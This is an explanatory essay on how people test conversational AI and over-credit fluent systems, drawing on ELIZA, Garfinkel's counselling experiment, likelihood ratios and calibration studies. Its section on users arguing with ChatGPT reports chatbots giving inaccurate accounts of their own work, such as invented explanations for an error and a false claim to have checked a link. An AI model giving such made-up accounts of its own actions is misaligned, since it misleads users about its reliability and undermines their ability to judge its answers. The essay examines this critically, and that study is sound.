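# Why people test conversational AI badly and credit fluent systems with too much ability

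## What a test of an AI system's ability has to show

Most people find out what a conversational AI system can do by asking it something and reading the reply. Professional testers do much the same, with more questions and stricter marking. Alan Turing proposed a version of this method in 1950, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, convinced some of them that it understood. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have since studied how such judgements go wrong. People credit a system with abilities it lacks (over-attribution) and also deny it abilities it has (under-attribution).

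Developers build chatbots on language models, programs that take in a text, called the prompt, and produce more text. Training adjusts a model to predict each word in an enormous quantity of human writing from the words before it. To produce a reply, the model computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions. The training text covers nearly every subject people write about, and most of it is grammatical, so almost any question gets a reply in good prose, even when the model has little information on the subject. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), models trained on enough text imitate human writing so well that the two are hard to tell apart using software.

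Whether a particular AI system has a particular ability is a factual question in each case, and the answer is often yes. In late 2026, these systems do much more than chat. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes models that reason through problems in several steps, write and run code, and search the web. Training on prediction also puts no obvious ceiling on what a model can learn. The textbook describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model developed an internal record of the board anyway, and when the researchers edited that record, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited position.

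### Performance and ability

Performance is what a system does on a given occasion. Ability, which linguists and psychologists call competence, is what it can do reliably across the range of cases that a skill's name covers. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 for speakers of a language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip.

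A tester can address the gap by removing obstacles to performance, as Firestone's example from research on infants shows. Babies have poor control of their hands, so dropping their favourite toys does not show that they are unaware that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists instead showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the babies stared longer at the floating one, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability.

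Saying that a program "knows" something tends to start an argument about whether programs know anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid this argument by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar account from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Under these definitions, the tester must still decide such things as which conditions count as ideal and how reliably the model must succeed.

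The tester also has to decide what counts as the "system". Van Duijn and colleagues report that language models that failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably when explicit steps for reasoning and checking were added. One can describe this as a new ability of the enlarged system or as help in showing an ability the models already had. A tester who makes a claim about ability should at least say whether the tested system included those steps.

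Nobody can observe an ability directly. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing tests of language software, describes a test as a way to gather indirect evidence of an ability, and such evidence can mislead. A system may pass a test without having the ability (a false pass) or fail despite having it (a false failure). Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the two with a student who cheats and a student who knows the material but fails because of nerves. Like the nervous student, a language model that has not been trained to answer questions may be unable to reply in the format a test demands, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it has the ability.

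Millière and Rathkopf observe that when researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models, they almost always use it to question whether a success shows competence, and hardly ever to question whether a failure shows a lack of it.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Either property is easy to get alone, because a test that fails every output is sound and one that passes every output is complete.

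### How much a result is worth

A pass is worth something only to the extent that a system without the ability would probably have failed. Probability theory gives this idea an exact form, the likelihood ratio:

P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

The upper term is the probability of a pass if the system has the ability, and the lower term is the probability of a pass if it does not. The ratio tells a tester how far to change their mind. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 80% is odds of 4:

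posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the tester's odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The rule comes from writing Bayes' theorem once for "the system has the ability" and once for "it does not", then dividing the first equation by the second. The overall probability of a pass appears in both equations and cancels.

Doctors use the same arithmetic. In *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of an 80-year-old man who takes a blood test for prostate cancer. The test is positive in 72% of men who have the cancer and 7% of men who do not, a ratio of 10.3. Habibzadeh assumes that the cancer was 80% likely before the test, which is odds of 4.0. A positive result multiplies these to 41.2, or a probability of 98%. For a negative result, the ratio is 28% to 93%, or about 0.3, which would reduce the odds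 to 1.2, so the man would still be slightly more likely than not to have cancer. Similarly, if a tester has good reason to expect an ability, one failure on a test that able systems quite often fail should lower the estimated probability of that ability but not rule it out.

A text is fluent if it is grammatical, natural and well organised, whether or not it is true. Suppose that people who know a topic explain it fluently 90% of the time, and people who don't know it do so 10% of the time. A fluent explanation then multiplies the odds that the speaker knows the topic by 9, the ratio of 90% to 10%. A listener who began at even odds should end at 90%. Now suppose that a language model explains topics fluently 99% of the time whether or not it has the knowledge. The ratio is then 1, and a fluent explanation leaves the odds unchanged. A medical article, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous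 meningitis*, describes a test with a ratio of 1 as having no diagnostic value. A listener who applies the ratio of 9, which is correct for people, to the model ends up with odds nine times too high.

The table sets these two cases beside some others, again with invented figures.

| Result | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of ability afterwards, from a 50% start |
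|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person explains a topic fluently | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| A model explains a topic fluently | 99% | 99% | 1 | 50% |
| A model gets a yes-or-no question right | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| A model finds a number that is hard to guess | 90% | 2% | 45 | 98% |
| A model fails to find that number | 10% | 98% | 0.1 | 9% |

If each right answer to a yes-or-no question multiplies the odds that a system has an ability by 1.9, five right answers multiply them by about 25. Fluent explanations multiply the odds by 1, however many there are, so a long and pleasant conversation can leave a person much more confident and no better informed. Multiplying the results this way is valid only if they are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Inductive Logic* sets out this condition, which here means that, given whether the system has the ability, the outcome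 of one question must not change the probabilities for the next. If all five questions contain the same accidental clue, a model that exploits it once will probably exploit it five times, and the five right answers are little more evidence than one.

These probabilities are largely unknown for real systems, and the lower term is harder to estimate because it concerns how a system would behave without the ability. Years of listening to experts and bluffers give people a rough figure for other people, but few users have comparable experience with language models. Exact figures are often unnecessary, though. *Inductive Logic* points out that a tester may be able to put bounds on the ratio even when its two terms are vague. For example, a system that guesses blindly on a multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time, so a correct answer can multiply the odds of ability relative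 to guessing by at most 4.

The same reasoning explains why one success can sometimes be strong evidence. A system that lacked the ability would have almost no chance of producing a long, correct proof of a new theorem by luck, so such a proof is overwhelming evidence that the system can do that piece of mathematics. It is weaker evidence of mathematical ability in general. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that one success does not establish a capacity and one failure does not disprove it, and this warning applies most strongly to broad capacities such as "reasoning".

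A test with a broad name may also measure something other than the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures that ability. The idea comes from psychological testing, where examiners want to measure things, such as personality, that they cannot check directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score language models, and ask how far a score supports the claim that people draw from it. One of their examples is a mathematics exam for students who may not use calculators. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is a poor guide to how a system handles awkward numbers. A test can also underrate a system, as when an arithmetic test accepts answers only in a rigid format and so partly measures the ability to follow formats.

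### The four steps of a judgement

Someone judging a system chooses a question, reads the answer, marks it, and infers from the mark how the system will do elsewhere. Bean and colleagues divide formal tests into roughly parallel parts: the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim the researchers make. In conversation, all four steps can take a few seconds, and people may not notice that reading and marking are separate. But any one step can fail even when the others go well.

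A shopkeeper who wants to know whether a chatbot can work out discounts might ask it for 10% off a price of 50. If the chatbot answers 45, it is correct, but this sum is so common that a model could reproduce the answer from its training text without being able to calculate anything. The correct answer is therefore about as likely from a chatbot that can't work out discounts as from one that can (a likelihood ratio near 1).

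The tester then chooses a better problem, with an odd percentage, several items and a tax to add at the end. The chatbot's explanation leaves out a step, but she knows how such sums work and fills it in without noticing, a habit of listeners called repair. She is then marking partly her own work. Or she may read the answer exactly as written but mark it badly, giving credit for a clear layout despite a wrong total, or rejecting a right total because the chatbot rounded it at a different point than she would have.

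Lenient and harsh judges weaken a test's evidence in different ways. Suppose, again with invented figures, that systems with the ability pass a question 90% of the time and systems without it pass 10% of the time, so a pass has a ratio of 9. A lenient judge who turns half of all wrong answers into passes raises those rates to 95% and 55%, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. A harsh judge who rejects half of all right answers lowers the rates to 45% and 5%. A pass then still has a ratio of 9, but the ratio for a failure rises from 0.11, which is strong evidence against the ability, to 0.58, which is weak evidence.

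Even a well-run test can lead people to conclude too much. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot a good question about a discount, reads the answer as written and marks it correctly. If the answer is right, she might trust the chatbot with her tax return. If it is wrong, she might decide that the chatbot is useless for anything involving numbers. Either conclusion goes well beyond her evidence, which was only about discounts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people generalising from what a model had got right or wrong to where else it might succeed, and found the pattern regular enough to predict.

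## How people fill in the gaps in what a machine says

The shopkeeper who supplied a missing step in a chatbot's sum was doing what people do in every conversation. Speakers leave out much of what they mean, and listeners fill it in. The philosopher Paul Grice described how this works in his 1967 lectures. He argued that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, meaning that they try to make each remark serve the conversation's purpose. In practice, they give enough information but not too much, say only what they believe, keep to the point and try to be clear.

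In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stopped car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she replies that there is a garage round the corner. Her reply does not mention petrol, but the driver assumes she means it to be relevant and infers that the garage is probably open and sells petrol. He then credits her with having meant that, and will feel misled if he learns she knew the garage was shut. Listeners do this kind of repair quickly and easily miss the last step, in which they treat something they worked out as something the speaker said.

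Listeners can fill in the gaps in a remark whether or not anyone meant anything by it. They only need words they can interpret charitably, and a very simple program can produce those.

### What ELIZA did and what its users added

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Users typed to it on a typewriter connected to a computer, and it typed back. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained how the program worked, partly to make it seem less magical. He expected readers who saw the procedures to think "I could have written that" and to regard the program as a curiosity.

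One of Weizenbaum's example sentences is "It seems that you hate me". ELIZA scans a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. The list includes "you", along with several decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. One pattern is any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The sentence fits, so the program cuts it into four parts and applies a reassembly rule for that pattern.

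| Part | The user's words | What the reassembly rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It seems that | Drops them |
| 2 | you | Replaces it with "I" |
| 3 | hate | Copies it |
| 4 | me | Replaces it with "you" |

The rule also adds a stock phrase at the front, producing the reply "What makes you think I hate you". If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", the pattern would not have matched because the sentence has no "me", and the program would have tried another. When the program finds no keyword, it types an all-purpose remark or a line it built from something the user typed earlier.

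When a user types "It seems that you hate me", the program replies "What makes you think I hate you". It copies only "hate" unchanged from the user's sentence, and it has no information about what the word means. It would answer "It seems that you photograph me" with "What makes you think I photograph you". A person who reads the first reply assumes that somebody is asking, has noticed an accusation, and wants to know the reasons for it.

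Weizenbaum chose a setting that made it easy for people to fill in the gaps. ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the therapist knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, as well as the background knowledge, insight and reasoning attributed to the other party.

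Weizenbaum's published sample conversation with ELIZA, in which a user complains about men, a boyfriend and a father, reads like a connected interview. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told readers that any continuity they had perceived was "entirely illusionary", because every reply except the last responded only to the line just before it. The last reply looks the most insightful. When the user types the single word "Bullies", ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had found no keyword and had fallen back on a stored line.

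There is little evidence of how users reacted to ELIZA. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, quotes Weizenbaum's remark that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In 1967 he added a story about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. But she knew it was a machine, and he did not record her reasons. She might have wanted to type about private matters without her employer in the room, whatever she thought of the program.

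Weizenbaum later used stronger language. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) quotes him as writing that very short exposures to his program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His two papers contain no count of users, no measurements and no comparison group. He also told first-time users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to step out of the role, which makes it hard to separate those who believed from those who played along. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, he never used the program for research on how people interpret machines. The "ELIZA effect" now refers to reading far more understanding into a program's words than the program has. The effect may well be real, but the stories that gave it its name are weak evidence for it.

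### Finding advice in random answers

An experiment without a computer provides better evidence of how much listeners contribute. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel made it well known in his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, his 1959 conference paper first published in full sixty years later (Garfinkel, 2019), gives transcripts and a long list of findings.

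Garfinkel offered students advice on personal problems from a supposed counsellor who could answer only yes or no. Each student asked roughly ten questions and commented aloud on each answer with the microphone off. The experimenter had chosen the answers at random before hearing any questions.

One student who was behind in physics asked whether he should switch to mathematics and was told no. He was then told that he could get a physics degree and improve his study habits, and that he should not study at home or come to the university in the evenings, but should study in the campus library. Then the answers reversed. He could not develop the habits he needed, would not get the degree and should quit. He would still get the air force commission he wanted, although he had just explained that it required a degree. The student concluded that it would be foolish to keep working towards a degree,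 and added that he had felt all along that inventing, the work he was interested in, did not require one. He came away with fairly coherent advice that agreed with something he already thought.

Other students coped in similar ways. They felt they were hearing directly what the counsellor had in mind. If two answers conflicted, they decided that he had learned more in the meantime, or had changed his mind, or that they had phrased the question badly. When an answer did not fit the question, they sometimes revised the question in retrospect so that it did. They also credited the counsellor with their own thoughts. When the physics student asked whether to come in every night after supper to study, and heard "no", he reported that the counsellor "says I shouldn't come to school and study".

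Some students suspected a trick, but Garfinkel found that their suspicions faded when the answers made good sense, and were least likely to last when the answers matched what the student already preferred. Even the suspicious students tended to hear a plan behind the answers, which they took to be a plan to deceive them. Afterwards, all of them were surprised at how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

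Garfinkel described most of these findings with words such as "typical" and "many" and gave few counts. He also had no comparison group who talked to a real counsellor, so the experiment cannot show how much more sense students would have found in real advice. But they found a good deal of sense in answers that contained none. People who feel that an adviser's answers make sense therefore have much weaker evidence of the adviser's competence than they think.

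### The help that people give to machines

Garfinkel's students thought that a person was answering. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the sociologist Harry Collins extended the idea to machines that people know to be machines. On his account, a machine can mimic people if they can mimic it, help it out or overlook its mistakes. For example, some old pocket calculators display 1.9999999 when a user divides 2 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3. The user reads this as 2 and concludes that the calculator can do the sum, even though the user rounded the figure and knew that rounding was right.

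Collins returned to repair in a chapter on language in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), and warned that people might surrender to "stupid computers" long before any clever ones arrived. In *Computer says*, a review of the book, Timms (2018) cites an airline ticket system that failed to recognise "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person. A clerk would have resolved the mismatch at a glance, but such systems don't make the allowances for people that people constantly make for them.

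This part of the argument has dated. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Collins did not think deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, had brought machines close to human thought and behaviour. Chatbots in 2026 easily handle nicknames, misspellings and half-finished questions, so they now do a good deal of repair themselves. People still help, though. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a recipe for six, corrects one odd quantity, ignores a paragraph about wine and picks the best of three suggested desserts. The dinner may be excellent, but it shows what the person and the chatbot can do together. To judge the chatbot alone, a tester would have to look at the recipe as the chatbot wrote it.

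### What skimming hides

Readers can also make a text seem better than it is by not reading it closely. In February 2019, OpenAI published samples from GPT-2, an early language model. The most famous was a mock news report about scientists discovering a herd of unicorns. Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, wrote that the samples all looked normal when she skimmed them, and that she would not have noticed a machine had written them.

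When she read the samples attentively, she found contradictions and nonsense. The scientist in the unicorn report names the animals after their distinctive horn, but the name, "Ovid's Unicorn", has nothing to do with a horn. The next sentence gives them four horns. The report later suggests that unicorns may have come about when a human met a unicorn, which assumes that unicorns already existed. In a sample written as a fantasy novel, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Another sample describes a laboratory that reconstructs President Kennedy's brain from a sample taken near his upper chest.

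Readers need no special knowledge to spot these contradictions; they only have to remember one sentence while reading the next. Constantin did this with a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, and found it absurd. Her attention drifted during a sample about video games, and it seemed fine. She also wrote that when a paragraph does not sink in, the reader assumes the fault is her own and takes the author's word for it. This is an extreme form of repair, because the reader credits the writer with a meaning without working out what it is. Constantin proposed treating any passage one has not understood as if one had never read it.

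Her evidence is her own introspection about samples that OpenAI had picked for their quality, plus a few acquaintances who found nothing wrong even when asked to look for flaws. But a commenter on her essay found GPT-2's text obviously incoherent.

Contradictions this plain are rare in current models, so the careful reading Constantin recommends will turn up much less than it did in 2019. The gaps readers fill now are subtler and often lie in what a text leaves out. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to check a lease for risky clauses, and it lists four. If a lawyer had sent that list, the tenant could infer that no other clause was worth mentioning, because a cooperative speaker gives enough information. The tenant will probably draw the same inference from the chatbot's list. The inference may be correct, since a good system may have gone through every clause, but the tenant can't tell from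 the list, which would look the same if the system had missed two more.

### When the answer is plainly wrong

Weizenbaum observed that people defend a good opinion of a conversational partner only up to a point. At first, an odd reply may even improve that opinion, because they invent a clever reason for it. When the excuses become too many or contradict each other, they decide that the partner is not so smart after all.

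Two recent studies looked at what people do around that point. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Erdal looked for cases in which a user noticed an error and kept pursuing it for several turns, found 24, and analysed six of them closely. (Linguists who study conversation use "repair" in a narrower sense, for the moment when people stop the talk to clear up a misunderstanding, and Erdal follows them.)

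A user asked a chatbot to describe the asteroid Perdix, and it gave the catalogue number as 11195. The user asked whether it wasn't 8758, and the chatbot apologised and agreed. The user then asked why it had given the wrong number, whether it had hallucinated (stated something false as fact), and where it had found the wrong information. The chatbot gave a reasonable-sounding reply to each question, at one point suggesting that it might have mixed up two pieces of information. Erdal points out that the model had no memory of why it had produced the first number, so these replies could not be reports of what had happened. But they sounded like explanations, and the conversation moved on, ending with the user asking the same chatbot for an overview of Perdix.

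Another user lost patience after several wrong links to a laptop software page and wrote the complaint that gave the thesis its title, addressing the chatbot as both "a robot" and "mister". The chatbot replied that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked anything. In a third conversation, a user asked about a Canadian court case on a patient's right to refuse treatment, and the chatbot described a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case and got the same story, then started a new conversation and asked again, as one might restart a jammed machine. This time the chatbot said the patient was a girl whose parents had refused blood transfusions.

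The users in these conversations noticed the error and stayed to argue. The cases are therefore useful for studying how people respond to an error they notice, but they cannot show how often users miss an error or leave the conversation.

Experience seems to affect how people explain a system's nonsense. Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, describes interviews with 20 people who had used ChatGPT 3.5 and seen it produce nonsense. Participants who had a background in computer science or had used language models regularly took the nonsense for an error, while novices thought the model was acting of its own accord. The nonsense also abruptly changed how participants saw the system, from a soothing, polite helper to an obscure alien or a human-like being that might be hostile to people.

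The novices resemble Garfinkel's suspicious students. They no longer assumed that the speaker was helpful, but they still assumed that there was a speaker with intentions, so they attributed a malfunction to a motive. With 20 participants and one old model, the study can suggest this pattern but cannot show how common it is. Error was the better explanation for the nonsense here, but a user who accepts it may then wrongly dismiss everything else the system can do.

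### Why repair works with people and can fail with machines

One might object that repair is a skill, and that conversation would be impossible without it. Drivers who follow a passer-by's directions usually find petrol. Weizenbaum himself held that no person fully understands another, and that people get by with understanding good enough for their purpose. According to Erdal, Garfinkel thought ELIZA's users were applying the routine methods people use to make sense of all conversation, and he rejected the idea that they were deluded.

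Garfinkel was right about the method, but a habit that is sensible in general can still give poor evidence in a particular case. The driver's guess is good for three reasons. The passer-by based her reply on what she knows about the garage, she and the driver share a lot of background that narrows down what she could have meant, and she will probably call after him if he sets off in the wrong direction. In Garfinkel's experiment, the answers did not depend on the student's questions, so the student supplied all the sense, and a later answer could correct a wrong reading only by luck. ELIZA's replies depended on the user's words but not on their meaning.

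Current language models often have the information that a reader fills in for them, and in those cases the reader's repair is accurate. But the text alone may not show whether the model had the information. Models learn from the writing of people who left out what they expected their readers to fill in. A model can copy this habit whether or not it could supply the missing part itself, so a neat omission is almost no evidence either way.

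An examiner who refused to fill in any gaps would wrongly fail some answers, such as one that leaves out a step any competent person would skip. A human candidate would get the benefit of the doubt, and there is no reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

A tester can often avoid choosing between generosity and strictness by asking for the missing part. Weizenbaum took a step toward this in 1967 with a new version of ELIZA, which he designed to reveal misunderstandings that the old one would have concealed. A user gave it formulas for the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, told it that a ball had a radius of 10, and asked for the ball's area. Nobody had told the program what shape a ball is, so it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, and it proposed a sphere. This exchange showed the user what information the program lacked, so the user supplied it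 knowingly.

Asking a chatbot to explain a past answer can produce an invented explanation, as the Perdix conversation shows, and the listener then has to repair that too. It is safer to ask for something the tester can check, such as the skipped line of the calculation or the wording of the clause in the lease.

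## Why fluent and confident wording is taken for knowledge

Checking a chatbot's answer takes time and often requires the knowledge the reader was asking for. Most readers instead judge the answer by how easily it reads, how long and detailed it is, how confident and friendly it sounds, and how quickly it arrived. These cues can sway readers even when the answer has no gaps for them to fill in themselves.

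### What the cues mean between people

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily someone takes in information. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy ones true more often. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and most statements people have met before are true, so ease is a weak sign of truth. In 2006, Danny Oppenheimer found that readers also thought an author less intelligent when needlessly long words made the text harder to read.

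Length and detail are harder to fake, because someone who knows little about boilers is likely to say something silly when writing three hundred specific words on why one has stopped working. Warmth is a less reliable cue, but a doctor who remembers what a patient said last month has at least been paying attention.

Confidence is a useful signal because people are usually surer when they are right. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reviews research showing that people reveal their confidence through response times, movements and tone of voice as well as in words. Groups make better decisions than individuals only when their members share how confident they are. According to research summarised in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people are also more likely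 to ask for advice when the adviser seems expert or confident.

Most of these cues help us judge people because faking them takes effort or risks a person's reputation. A colleague who is often certain and wrong loses credibility, and a long answer takes time to write. A language model can produce another two hundred words in seconds and has no reputation among colleagues to lose. The Atlantic's *Chatbots Sound Like They’re Posting on LinkedIn* (2023) described early chatbots as fluent in the measured, pleasant prose of American office work, a style that readers associate with institutions and that sounds the same whether the content is true or invented. Speed is a partial exception. A chatbot's delay depends on its hardware and on how much it writes, but some current systems also do more computation on harder problems, so a pause can indicate difficulty to a user who knows how the system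 works.

Oppenheimer, now at Carnegie Mellon University, has since studied how chatbots express confidence. In the university's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, he points out that people have practised reading other people's confidence since birth, and warns that an assertive answer may make them less sceptical of a claim that seems doubtful. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and concludes that chatbots present a new problem.

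### Good language and good thought

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues give the best-known account of this mistake in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They separate two sets of skills. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's words and rules, which lets a speaker produce correct sentences. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge, memory of what has happened so far and a sense of what other people have in mind.

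Part of their evidence is that some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Brain scans also show that the areas that respond to language do little during such tasks. If language and thought can be separate in people, a system could plausibly have one without the other. But nearly every well-formed paragraph people have read came from someone who could think, so they infer good thought from good language without noticing.

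Mahowald and colleagues also describe the reverse mistake, in which people see a model fail at reasoning and conclude that it hasn't really learned language either. This under-attribution was common among critics of early models.

The argument requires only that a system can write fluently without reasoning well, and early models did this when they wrote smooth paragraphs about impossible events. This answers the objection that the human brain tells us little about how a language model works, since a model might use the same machinery for grammar and reasoning. A more serious difficulty is deciding where language ends and thought begins, because a proof, for example, is also a piece of writing. Readers who credit a system with mathematical ability because its proof is valid are judging the content, but they commit the fallacy if they credit it because the text sounds like a proof.

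Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without the work of judging it. In their view, the problem remains even when the answer is right, because the user still hasn't judged it.

The thesis makes two claims that are easily confused. The first, which experiments can test, is that users' belief in an answer depends on how plausible it is and hardly at all on how accurate it is. The second is about what counts as knowing, and experiments can't settle it. People take most of what they know on trust from doctors, encyclopaedias and timetables, and few would say that a traveller who believes the timetable doesn't know when the train leaves. If trusting a reliable source is good enough there, what matters with a chatbot is how reliable it is and whether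 people's trust matches its reliability. The thesis also assumes that language models don't evaluate claims themselves, which is harder to defend for systems that look up sources and run calculations before they answer.

### How well readers separate right answers from wrong ones

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands used chatbot dialogues about *The Lord of the Rings*, independently varying whether the chatbot wrote fluently or curtly and whether it got its facts right. The main finding, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, was that users rated an eloquent system with incorrect information as highly as a curt system with correct answers.

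This result shows that good style can make up for factual errors in a reader's overall opinion. The readers may still have noticed the errors and taken off marks for them, but taken off just as many for curtness. Comparing ratings of fluent dialogues with and without errors would separate these explanations. If readers rated the two alike, they either missed the errors or did not care. Curtness may also deserve some penalty, because a clipped reply can leave out things the user wanted to know. As a measure of the two systems' knowledge, though, the ratings would give the eloquent system too much credit and the curt one too little.

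Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers follows the accuracy of those answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups got multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, which untrained people answer little better than by guessing, and another group got trivia questions.

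The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They used two measures. Calibration error captures whether answers that people rate as 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. To compute it, the researchers sort the estimates into bands and compare, within each band, the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct:

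calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in band × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in each of another 40, of which half are right. The reader's error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0, or 18 percentage points. When readers saw explanations by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, their error was about 29 points, mostly because they were too confident. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

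The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), depends only on whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones, not on the general level of confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Model and questions | Share of answers that were right | Readers' AUC | Model's own AUC |
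|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.59 | 0.78 |

An AUC can be turned into a rough likelihood ratio by assuming that the ratings of right and wrong answers form bell curves of the same width. With an AUC of 0.59, a rating above the midpoint between the two averages is about 1.3 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. An explanation that sounds right should therefore raise a reader's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to about 56%. The model's own confidence, with an AUC of 0.75, has a ratio of about 2.2 and would raise the estimate to 68%. The models' confidence was thus a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of that information.

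The readers' overconfidence may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to spread the model's confidence roughly evenly from low to high, which gave them many more wrong answers than an ordinary sample would contain. Someone who had learned from experience that a chatbot is right 80% of the time would look overconfident on such a set without being mistaken about the chatbot in general. That expectation would raise the ratings of right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't explain the AUC.

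In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. The longest had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, and the shortest were a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. The long explanations included reasons, which these readers mostly lacked the background to judge.

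Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' explanations sound confident. Developers train chatbots on human preferences, and people like detailed answers. A model that has already given an answer may also write whatever text best fits it, much as people convince themselves that a choice they have already made was right.

All three models are now old, so their accuracy doesn't show how accurate current systems are. Readers may have changed less than the models. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated chatbot responses on gardening, mathematics and medicine, and gave correct ones an average of 3.78 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. The difference is real but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The subject also affected their ratings, as they were warier of medical responses than of the others.

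As systems improve, trusting them by habit becomes more reasonable, but the remaining errors become harder to find. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes this point about plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, and suggests that people may stop checking facts once the answers are right often enough. When an answer's wording is about equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio near 1), the best estimate of the chance that it is right is the system's track record on similar questions. A reader who knows that a system gets 95% of such questions right should be about 95% sure of a polished answer, and almost as sure of a clumsy one.

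### Confidence, speed and presumed skill

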